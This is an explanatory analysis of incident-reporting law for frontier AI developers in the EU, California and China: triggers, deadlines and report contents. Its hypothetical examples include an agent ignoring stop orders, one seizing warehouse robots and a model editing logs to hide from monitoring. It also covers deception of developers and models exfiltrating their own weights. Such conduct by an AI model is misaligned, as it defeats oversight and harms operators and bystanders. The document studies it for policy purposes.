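# Serious incident reporting duties for frontier AI developers in the EU, California and China

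## What an incident reporting duty is, and where the three laws came from

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong. Airlines, drug makers, hospitals and nuclear plants already have such duties. Developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, became subject to them only in 2025 and 2026, chiefly through three bodies of law: the European Union's AI Act, the California statute SB 53, and China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. The EU and California wrote their rules specifically for AI, while China's cover AI developers because they apply to anyone who runs a network.

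### Why governments want the reports

An AI model usually misbehaves on its developer's servers, where the public can't see it, and the developer owns the logs that show what it did. Arnold and Llerena, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), call this a knowledge gap, because companies understand the technology and its risks far better than governments do and may well prefer to keep a serious event to themselves. The gap was clear in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test at OpenAI. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained afterwards that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

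Incident reporting is still needed when developers test a model before release. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws on a school of safety research which holds that severe accidents in complex systems are inevitable given enough time, and adds that new abilities can emerge in a model after its release. Reports also help other developers. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, often works on several companies' models. The other companies will learn of the weakness only if somebody tells them.

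Reporting costs a developer little, since the expense arises only when an incident happens, but it can be expensive for the authority. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports will cost CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits likely far exceed that. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee reports, since some evidence suggests low compliance with laws that require reports of vaccine reactions.

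Several private databases already collect AI incidents through voluntary reports, but Wei and Heim find that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from the incidents. Most of the top contributors to the best-known one, the AI Incident Database, come from civil society. They generally do not hold the developers' logs, so some gaps are to be expected.

### The five parts of a duty

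According to Bommasani and colleagues, the designer of a reporting system has to decide four things: which events must be reported, what information a report must contain, who must report and who receives the reports. A law with a deadline also has to specify a fifth, the fact that starts the reporting period.

1. Who must report. The developer is the obvious candidate, but a law can also bind the companies that build products on a model, or open a voluntary channel to the public, as California has done. The right answer depends on who knows what. In the United States, information on pesticide incidents comes from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and hospitals, because no single party sees all the damage.

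2. Which events count. A law can list kinds of harm, kinds of malfunction or kinds of attack, and it can set a threshold of severity below which no report is due.

3. What starts the deadline. The clock can run from the event itself, from the moment somebody at the company discovers it, or from the moment the company concludes that the event is of a reportable kind. Months can lie between the event and that conclusion.

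4. What the report must contain. California asks for little more than a date, a short description and the reasons why the event qualifies. China's list runs to the suspected attackers, the route they took and the weaknesses they used.

5. What the authority does with the report. It can investigate, warn other companies, publish statistics, or punish the company that reported.

The last part affects all the others, because a company that expects to be fined for what it reports will report less. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both safety learning and punishment, since the two goals call for opposite designs. American aviation avoided this problem by having NASA run a confidential reporting scheme. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots can report their mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them.

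In the EU and China, AI incident reports go to authorities that can penalise the sender, while California's go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In China, however, an operator that took appropriate precautions and reported properly may get a lighter penalty or none, according to the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

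### Weights, exfiltration, loss of control and near misses

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone with enough hardware can use it, while Google does not publish the weights of its Gemini models.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems meant to hold it. For example, an intruder might log in with an engineer's password and copy a closed model's weights to a server abroad. The original weights stay in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for a long time.

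Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or user set, and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, an agent told to delete old files from one server might find a password for several others and continue deleting files there, even after the operator tells it to stop.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI system in a hospital recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse spots the error before the patient gets it.

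Theft of a model's weights is a security problem, and loss of control over a model is a safety problem. Wei and Heim describe security as protecting an AI system from outsiders, and safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system. Weight theft fits naturally under a cybersecurity law, but it is much less obvious where such a law would cover a chatbot that gives a user lethal advice while its servers and network are working properly.

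### Harm triggers and hazard triggers

Wei and Heim describe a sequence of events that can lead to harm. It begins with a hazard, which is a flaw or dangerous condition in the system. When the system interacts with the outside world, the hazard becomes what they call a situation, which can produce an incident. The incident is a near miss if nobody gets hurt and a harm event if somebody does. A reporting duty with a hazard trigger applies near the start of this sequence, while one with a harm trigger applies only at the end.

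In the stolen weights example, a hazard trigger requires the developer to report when it discovers the copying, because someone else can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. A harm trigger requires a report only after use of the copy has harmed people, and only if someone connects that harm to the theft.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of reportable incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to the bill analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By Arnold and Llerena's count, three of the four categories now require harm. The committee's analysis describes the reporting mechanism as a way to identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes, but a category that applies only after a death or injury seems unlikely to do much of that.

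There are still reasonable arguments for starting with harm. Bommasani and colleagues advise beginning with a tightly defined set of harms and reviewing it regularly to decide whether to widen it, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. It is also easier to establish that an injury occurred than that a risk existed.

Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns only what it would have heard anyway. They want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has followed. They also point out that a hazard trigger can be circular. If a report is due only when an event demonstrates an increased risk of catastrophe, someone has to investigate the event to know whether the law requires a report, but the report was supposed to supply the facts for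 that investigation.

When accidents are common, requiring reports only after harm has occurred loses fairly little information, because the reports soon add up to a pattern. But a harm trigger produces almost no reports about an event that a government hopes never to see until it is too late for them to be useful.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, so it excludes near misses. However, a near miss can oblige a developer to review its own safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). China's rules require harm as well, but an event can be a cybersecurity incident without hurting anyone if it harms networks, information systems or data and that harm has an adverse effect on the country, society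 or the economy.

### Where the three laws came from

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes a law built around ranking AI uses by risk, from prohibited practices to uses with minimal or no risk. General-purpose models, which have no single use, have their own rules. Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, spent that year receiving information from developers and holding technical talks with them, according to the Commission.

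Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), so developers of general-purpose models are among the first to face enforcement. The incident reporting duty for these models applies to every company that offers one with systemic risk in the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The duty applies wherever the company is headquartered,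 as Stan noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California's law grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

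Newsom then commissioned the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted the recommendation and was much less demanding than SB 1047. Its drafters dropped a plan for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept a size threshold, a feature Newsom had criticized in his veto message.

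Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same terms as SB 53. SB 53's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations.

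China's rules grew out of its Cybersecurity Law, not the debate over frontier AI. Article 25 of that law already required network operators to report incidents. On 8 December 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of networks and online content, published a draft that spelled out the procedure, as described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *China’s Newly Released Draft Measures on Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*. The regulator issued the final measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November.

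China's 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents bind every network operator, Chinese or foreign, that builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one there. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), an official gave journalists three reasons for the measures: prompt reports help contain the damage, Article 25 of the Cybersecurity Law needed detail, and the United States, the EU, Australia and India had similar duties. The official did not mention AI. Huld (2025), in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, treats the measures as clarifying old obligations rather than creating new ones. China's AI-specific reporting duty is in a 2023 regulation on generative AI and concerns illegal content.

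## The EU duty for models with systemic risk

The EU's duty to report incidents involving the most capable AI models is one sentence of the AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. It binds the "provider" of such a model, normally the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name. The sentence doesn't set a deadline in days or list what a report should contain. The Code of Practice does both, so companies that have signed it know fairly exactly what to do, while the others have to work much of it out themselves.

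### Article 55(1)(c), phrase by phrase

A provider must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents. Only the reporting involves the government. Keeping track means having some way to notice that an incident has happened, which is hard when thousands of other companies run products on the model. Documenting means keeping the evidence, so a developer that reports promptly but has already deleted the logs has arguably still broken the law.

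It must do this "without undue delay". The EU's data protection law uses the same phrase for data breaches but adds a limit of 72 hours where feasible, whereas Article 55 sets no fixed deadline. Whether a delay is undue presumably depends on the reason for it. A week spent finding out whether the model played any part is easier to justify than a week spent preparing a press statement.

The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities, the regulators each member state designates under the Act. Article 55 does not specify when a national report is appropriate. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, omits the qualifier and calls for reports to both the Commission and the national authorities. A sensible reading is that developers should tell a national regulator about harm in its country that it has the power to address, but a cautious developer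 might send the report to both the AI Office and the national authorities regardless.

The provider must report "possible corrective measures" as well as the facts of the incident. The word "possible" suggests that this includes fixes the provider is still considering.

### The four harms

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

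- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the most detailed official explanation of these harms. It was written for the separate reporting duty on high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes models with systemic risk. But both duties use the same definition, so its terms probably mean the same thing for a model as for a high-risk system built on it, such as a hiring tool.

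Serious harm to health includes hospitalization, life-threatening illness and even temporary impairment of a bodily function. It also includes serious psychological illness that prevents someone from functioning day to day, which a chatbot could cause through conversation alone.

The infrastructure category covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include damage that forces an operator to rebuild physical infrastructure, patient records that nobody can restore, and a disabled power substation that would take years to replace. A cyberattack that blacked out a city for a day but left the equipment intact would probably not qualify, however many people it affected. Any deaths it caused would still count under the health category.

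The fundamental rights part of the definition omits the word "serious", so, read literally, it would make one unlawful rejection of a job applicant a serious incident. To avoid this, the Commission counts only infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. This limit may exclude few incidents for a model with hundreds of millions of users, since the same flaw can appear in every product that uses the model.

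The Commission considers property damage serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The repair cost should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, but it isn't decisive. For environmental damage, the Commission draws on existing EU environmental law and considers how extensive the damage is, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

### A definition for systems and a duty for models

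The definition covers incidents of an AI *system*, but Article 55 places the duty on the provider of a *model*. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is the product built around it, with an interface, instructions and often access to other software.

Article 55 does not specify what connection a model's developer must have to another company's incident before it has to report. Suppose a software firm builds a symptom checker on another company's model. The checker tells a man with chest pain to stay at home, and he dies. This looks like a serious incident because the symptom checker is an AI system, but the system belongs to the software firm. Read literally, the article would require every provider of a model with systemic risk to report every serious incident in every AI system, which nobody can have intended.

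Under Recital 115, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", and under Recital 114, the obligations apply whether the model stands alone or is part of a system or product. On that basis, the developer would have to report the symptom checker case if the model's answer caused the death. But recitals only help courts interpret a law and can't impose a duty on their own.

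The European Commission acknowledged in its draft guidance that the Act defines a serious incident only in relation to AI systems. It referred model providers to the Code of Practice and to its guidelines on general-purpose models, where it explains how it applies the term to them. Companies therefore know what the regulator expects, but a court could still disagree with the Commission's interpretation.

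The mismatch probably matters little for models in public use, since a model can hardly harm anyone except through a system. It matters more when there may be no system, such as when someone copies model weights from a storage server.

### What signatories of the Code promise

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (final version, 10 July 2025) has a safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk, and Commitment 9 of that chapter covers serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, consider the Code adequate for showing compliance with the Act.

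Signatories promise to look for incidents beyond their own servers by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. In the symptom checker example, the developer might first learn of the death from a newspaper. Signatories promise to make it easier for users, and for companies that modify the model or build on it, to report incidents to them or directly to the authorities. They also commit to considering the Code's suggested methods for monitoring a model after release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), privacy-preserving logs and checks for violations of the usage rules.

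The first report on an incident must cover the following, to the best of the signatory's knowledge:

- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately
- the harm, and the victim or affected group
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- the material available on the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do in response
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

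Signatories can leave two harder items for later reports. One is a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any related pattern they have noticed in their monitoring, such as data on near misses. A signatory must record any missing information in its report, and the level of detail should suit the incident's severity. The Code allows redactions only where other EU law requires them.

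The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Outcome | First report due within | One of the Act's four harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | Not by itself |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
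| Serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The Code permits later reports only in exceptional circumstances. Its deadlines are outer limits, because Commitment 9 repeats the Act's phrase "without undue delay". A company that has all the facts on the second day therefore shouldn't wait until the fifteenth.

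Developers have 10 days to report a death but only five to report a cyberattack, probably because an attack, like an infrastructure failure, may still be spreading when the report arrives, and the authorities can do something about it.

While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report with all the required information, including the root cause analysis, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. For example, if a signatory learns on 1 March that its model played a part in a user's death, the first report is due by 11 March. If it files that day and the incident is still open, an update is due by 8 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

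When several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them in one report, as long as it meets the deadlines for the earliest incident. This could save a lot of paperwork if one flaw harms dozens of people in a week.

Signatories keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The requirement covers relevant information gathered under Commitment 9, not every log the company has held. A developer that routinely deletes conversations after a month may therefore have no record of a conversation that a newspaper connects to a death half a year later.

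Near misses fall outside the reporting duty, but the AI Office may still learn of them through Model Reports. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report before release, explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, and the Code gives near misses involving the model "or a similar model" as an example. They must complete the update within a reasonable time and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. This process is much slower than incident reporting, and it depends on the signatory's own judgment that the near miss undermines its earlier reasoning.

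### Cybersecurity breaches and companies outside the Code

The Code's five-day category, serious cybersecurity breaches, has no obvious counterpart in Article 3(49). Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a manufacturer's network and encrypt its files, and the manufacturer restores everything from backups. Nobody is hurt, the disruption is reversible, and the machines still work. None of the Act's four harms clearly applies, but the attack could well be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

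A signatory that didn't want to report the attack could cite the Code's glossary. Where the chapter uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, such as "serious incident", the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation. On this argument, a breach must lead to one of the four harms before any report is due. The five-day limit would then only shorten the deadline for some reports otherwise due in 10 or 15 days.

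The Code's reporting timetable suggests that signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if it causes no death or damage. It lists such breaches separately from deaths, and signatories must report either if their model's involvement led to it. The examples of breaches are cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, including by the model itself. Copying weights does not itself kill anyone or damage the original, so exfiltration would be an odd example if the Code covered only breaches that cause death or damage. The Code therefore seems to go further than the Act, although a signatory could use the glossary to argue that it doesn't.

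The gap is narrower in practice because many breaches expose personal data. Data protection is a right under the EU's Charter, so an attack that revealed the conversations of millions of users could fall under the fundamental rights category even without the Code.

A developer that has not signed the Code still has the statutory duty to report. Under Article 55(2), it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It can design its own form and set its own deadlines, but the Commission decides whether they are adequate. If a breach has caused none of the four harms, the developer has a strong argument from the Act's text that it need not report it. Its position on timing is weaker, because the Commission will likely compare its procedures with the Code's, and a company that allowed itself 30 days to report a death would have trouble justifying that.

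The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company that signs it can still be found in breach. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms in its preamble that codes of this kind do not create a presumption of conformity. Only European harmonised standards do. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, which might have given the five-day deadline more legal weight.

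A signatory that fails to report a harmless breach has therefore broken a commitment in the Code but may not have infringed the Act. The Commission would most likely stop accepting the Code as evidence that the company complies with the Act and start asking it questions.

### The reporting template of November 2025

On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports. Its fields match the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission issued the template in PDF and Word formats and hoped it would make reporting consistent and transparent. The template is a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c) itself,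 so a company that has not signed the Code could presumably use it too.

When the Commission published the template, it said it wants developers to track and document information continuously, before any serious incident occurs. Evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered, and a company may have overwritten it by the time it learns of the harm. The Commission also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

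Lawyers at act legal compare that assurance to the EU's treatment of data breaches, where notifying the regulator does not automatically lead to a penalty, but they say it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. Their doubt is reasonable, because a full report has to describe which safeguards failed, and Article 55 separately requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model against cyberattack. A candid root cause analysis could therefore be good evidence that the company broke one of those other obligations, and the Commission's assurance does not rule out using it that way.

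The firm's lawyers also complain that the template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, although the Code provides for all three.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

The AI Act has another incident reporting duty in Article 73, which is easy to confuse with the one in Article 55. The Article 73 duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*.

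Article 73 sets its deadlines in the law itself. A report is generally due within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. Apart from the rule on widespread infringements, signatories to the Code accept the same limits for the same harms. Article 73 has no five-day category for cybersecurity breaches, another sign that the Code's drafters added it themselves.

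The reports normally go to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for product safety) in the member state where the incident occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. Article 55 sets no comparable deadline for the AI Office to act on a report about a model.

A provider that has reported under Article 73 must investigate without delay, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. A company that uses a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider when it identifies a serious incident. In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Article 55 places no such duty on companies that build on a general-purpose model, so the model's developer has to rely on its own monitoring, any reporting its contracts require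 and information that people volunteer.

If a provider of certain high-risk systems already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 of the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations. The same limit applies to medical devices.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, with a separate template for high-risk systems, and took comments until 7 November. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the date the Article 73 duty would begin to apply.

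Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. According to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. So until December 2027, nobody seems to have a duty to report under Article 73.

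Even after that date, it will not cover many older systems, because the EU's amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and many regulated products. If a frontier developer sold a hiring tool that ran on its own model, and the tool rejected women across several countries, the company could have to send the AI Office two reports, one about the tool under Article 73 and one about the model under Article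 55.

### Confidentiality, powers and fines

Article 55(3) applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to everything a developer submits, including trade secrets. According to the EU AI Office's Code, those rules require recipients to respect intellectual property and confidential business information and to protect what they receive with adequate cybersecurity. This protection matters because a good incident report may explain exactly how someone got past a model's safeguards.

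The disadvantage is that Article 55 contains no duty to publish reports or warn other developers. If a jailbreak that works on several companies' models contributes to a death, the AI Office may know about it within 10 days while the other companies remain vulnerable. Whether they receive a warning depends on what the AI Office decides and how much it can tell them without revealing a competitor's secrets.

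Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office's enforcement powers escalate, starting with requests for documents and information under Article 91. Such a request may be the main way to discover an unreported incident, since the AI Office doesn't hold the developer's logs. A developer that ignores the request, or sends an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine for that alone.

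If documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The same regulation governs proceedings that may end in a fine. It lets the company comment in writing on the Commission's preliminary findings, provides for access to the file and limitation periods, and protects confidential information.

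Fines are capped at 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same ceiling applies to a single late report and to deliberately concealing a death, though the fine for a late report would presumably be far lower than the ceiling.

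The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises, including products that developers build on their own models. It can inspect business premises in the EU, seal records and impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to cooperate. These powers apply to systems, so the AI Office can use them to investigate a developer's chatbot but not, on the face of the text, to investigate a missing incident report about the underlying model. It may use what it collects in an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include enforcing Article 55, so an inspection of the chatbot could still turn up usable evidence of an incident that the developer should have reported.

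## California's critical safety incident reports

SB 53 sets reporting deadlines in days and hours and lists what a report must include, details the EU mostly left to a voluntary code. But it lists few reportable events, so a developer can have an alarming failure on its own servers without having to report it to California.

### The four categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

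- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions

One injured person is enough for an incident to fall under the categories on model weights and loss of control. SB 53 doesn't define "bodily injury" or require the injury to be serious, so a broken finger would presumably count.

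Even the legislators who oversee the law have made mistakes about these thresholds. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, she said loss of control was reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or do a billion dollars of damage, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk and don't apply to loss of control. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), leaves out the deception category.

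Property damage alone doesn't make an incident involving model weights or loss of control reportable. Suppose an AI agent working for an insurer starts deleting customer records and continues after its operator orders it to stop, and the insurer loses $300 million. The developer doesn't have to report this, because nobody was hurt and the loss is well below the $1 billion that a catastrophic risk requires.

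SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" either. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the hearing that whether control has been lost depends on several factors, including whether the model was pursuing its objective and whether humans could contain its actions. A developer might therefore argue that an agent that injured someone while pursuing its assigned task was never out of control.

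### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

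- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The single-incident requirement can exclude large losses. If an unsupervised agent defrauded 200 companies of $10 million each, the developer could argue that the $2 billion in losses came from 200 separate incidents. The total includes intangible property, which might cover stolen trade secrets but does not cover a fall in a company's share price.

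The human oversight condition excludes many attacks in which people use a model as a tool. Kyla Guru, cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing about a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. If a similar campaign caused $2 billion of damage, the developer could argue that the people who did the rest supplied meaningful oversight. The attack would then fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded someone's control or helped with a weapon.

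The definition has three exclusions. It doesn't cover risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (SB 53's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It also doesn't cover lawful activity of the federal government, or harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material.

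SB 53 is less clear about how much harm has to occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed thousands, and the agent is released and kills ten people. On a narrow reading, the risk never materialized, because no more than 50 people died. A broader reading is that the risk was catastrophic and the ten deaths resulted from it. The narrow reading fits the word better, but courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in light of its purposes, which include prompt warning of risks to public safety.

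### Deception that hurts nobody

A developer may have to report deception even if it harms no one. But all five of these conditions must hold:

1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques. Openly ignoring an instruction is not enough.
2. It uses them against its developer. Deceiving a customer or another company doesn't count.
3. The deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
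4. It happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
5. It happens in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for evaluations is sensible, since researchers shouldn't have to report deception that their test was designed to elicit. It doesn't cover every evaluation, although Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the law in September 2026 as covering incidents that happen outside of an evaluation. A test of coding or hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so a model's tampering with its monitoring during such a test should still fall within the category if it meets the other conditions.

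The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is much harder to apply. Suppose a model doing routine work inside the company edits a log to hide that it used more computing time than allowed. This is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and it happened outside any test. One engineer might say it demonstrates a materially higher risk of 51 deaths or $1 billion in damage, because the model could hide a large violation the same way. Another might call it a bug in how the model handles limits. SB 53 doesn't specify what evidence would settle the question, or what level of risk to compare against.

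The developer makes this judgment first and may be the only one to make it. If it decides that the risk has not materially increased, it has no duty to report the deception to Cal OES. Arnold and Llerena criticize this circularity.

### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so it is unclear when the 15 days start if a company takes several weeks to work out what happened.

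If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Which authority is appropriate depends on the nature of the incident.

For example, if a developer learns on 3 March that an agent has taken over a warehouse's robots against its operator's orders and that one robot has broken a worker's arm, the developer must report to Cal OES by 18 March. If the developer then finds out at noon on 5 March that the agent still controls the robots and that people are working near them, it must alert the police or another suitable agency by noon on 6 March.

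SB 53 makes the 15-day rule "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a developer could argue that a call to the police replaces the report to Cal OES. A cautious company would contact both, because nothing in SB 53 requires the police to pass the information on to Cal OES.

A more serious weakness of the 24-hour rule is that it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a thief copies a model's weights and announces an attack for the next day, the danger is imminent, but neither deadline applies because the theft hasn't injured anyone yet. The developer would surely call the police anyway, but except in the deception category, the rule can require a warning only after some harm has occurred.

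### What a report contains

A report has four parts:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The developer in the warehouse example could probably comply with a three-sentence report: "On 3 March, a model took control of a warehouse's robots, and one of them broke a worker's arm. This was a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The incident was not associated with internal use."

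Such a report wouldn't identify the model, explain why it escaped its operator's control or describe any safeguard that failed. It wouldn't show whether the developer had fixed the problem or whether other customers were at risk. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to provide nearly all of this, in the first report or a later one.

California has no equivalent of those later reports. A developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report, but it doesn't have to. If it discovers two months later that the same flaw affects every copy of the model, it doesn't have to tell the state unless the flaw leads to another critical safety incident. A brief first report is reasonable, since a company may not know much after 15 days, and the state loses far more information by not requiring a second one.

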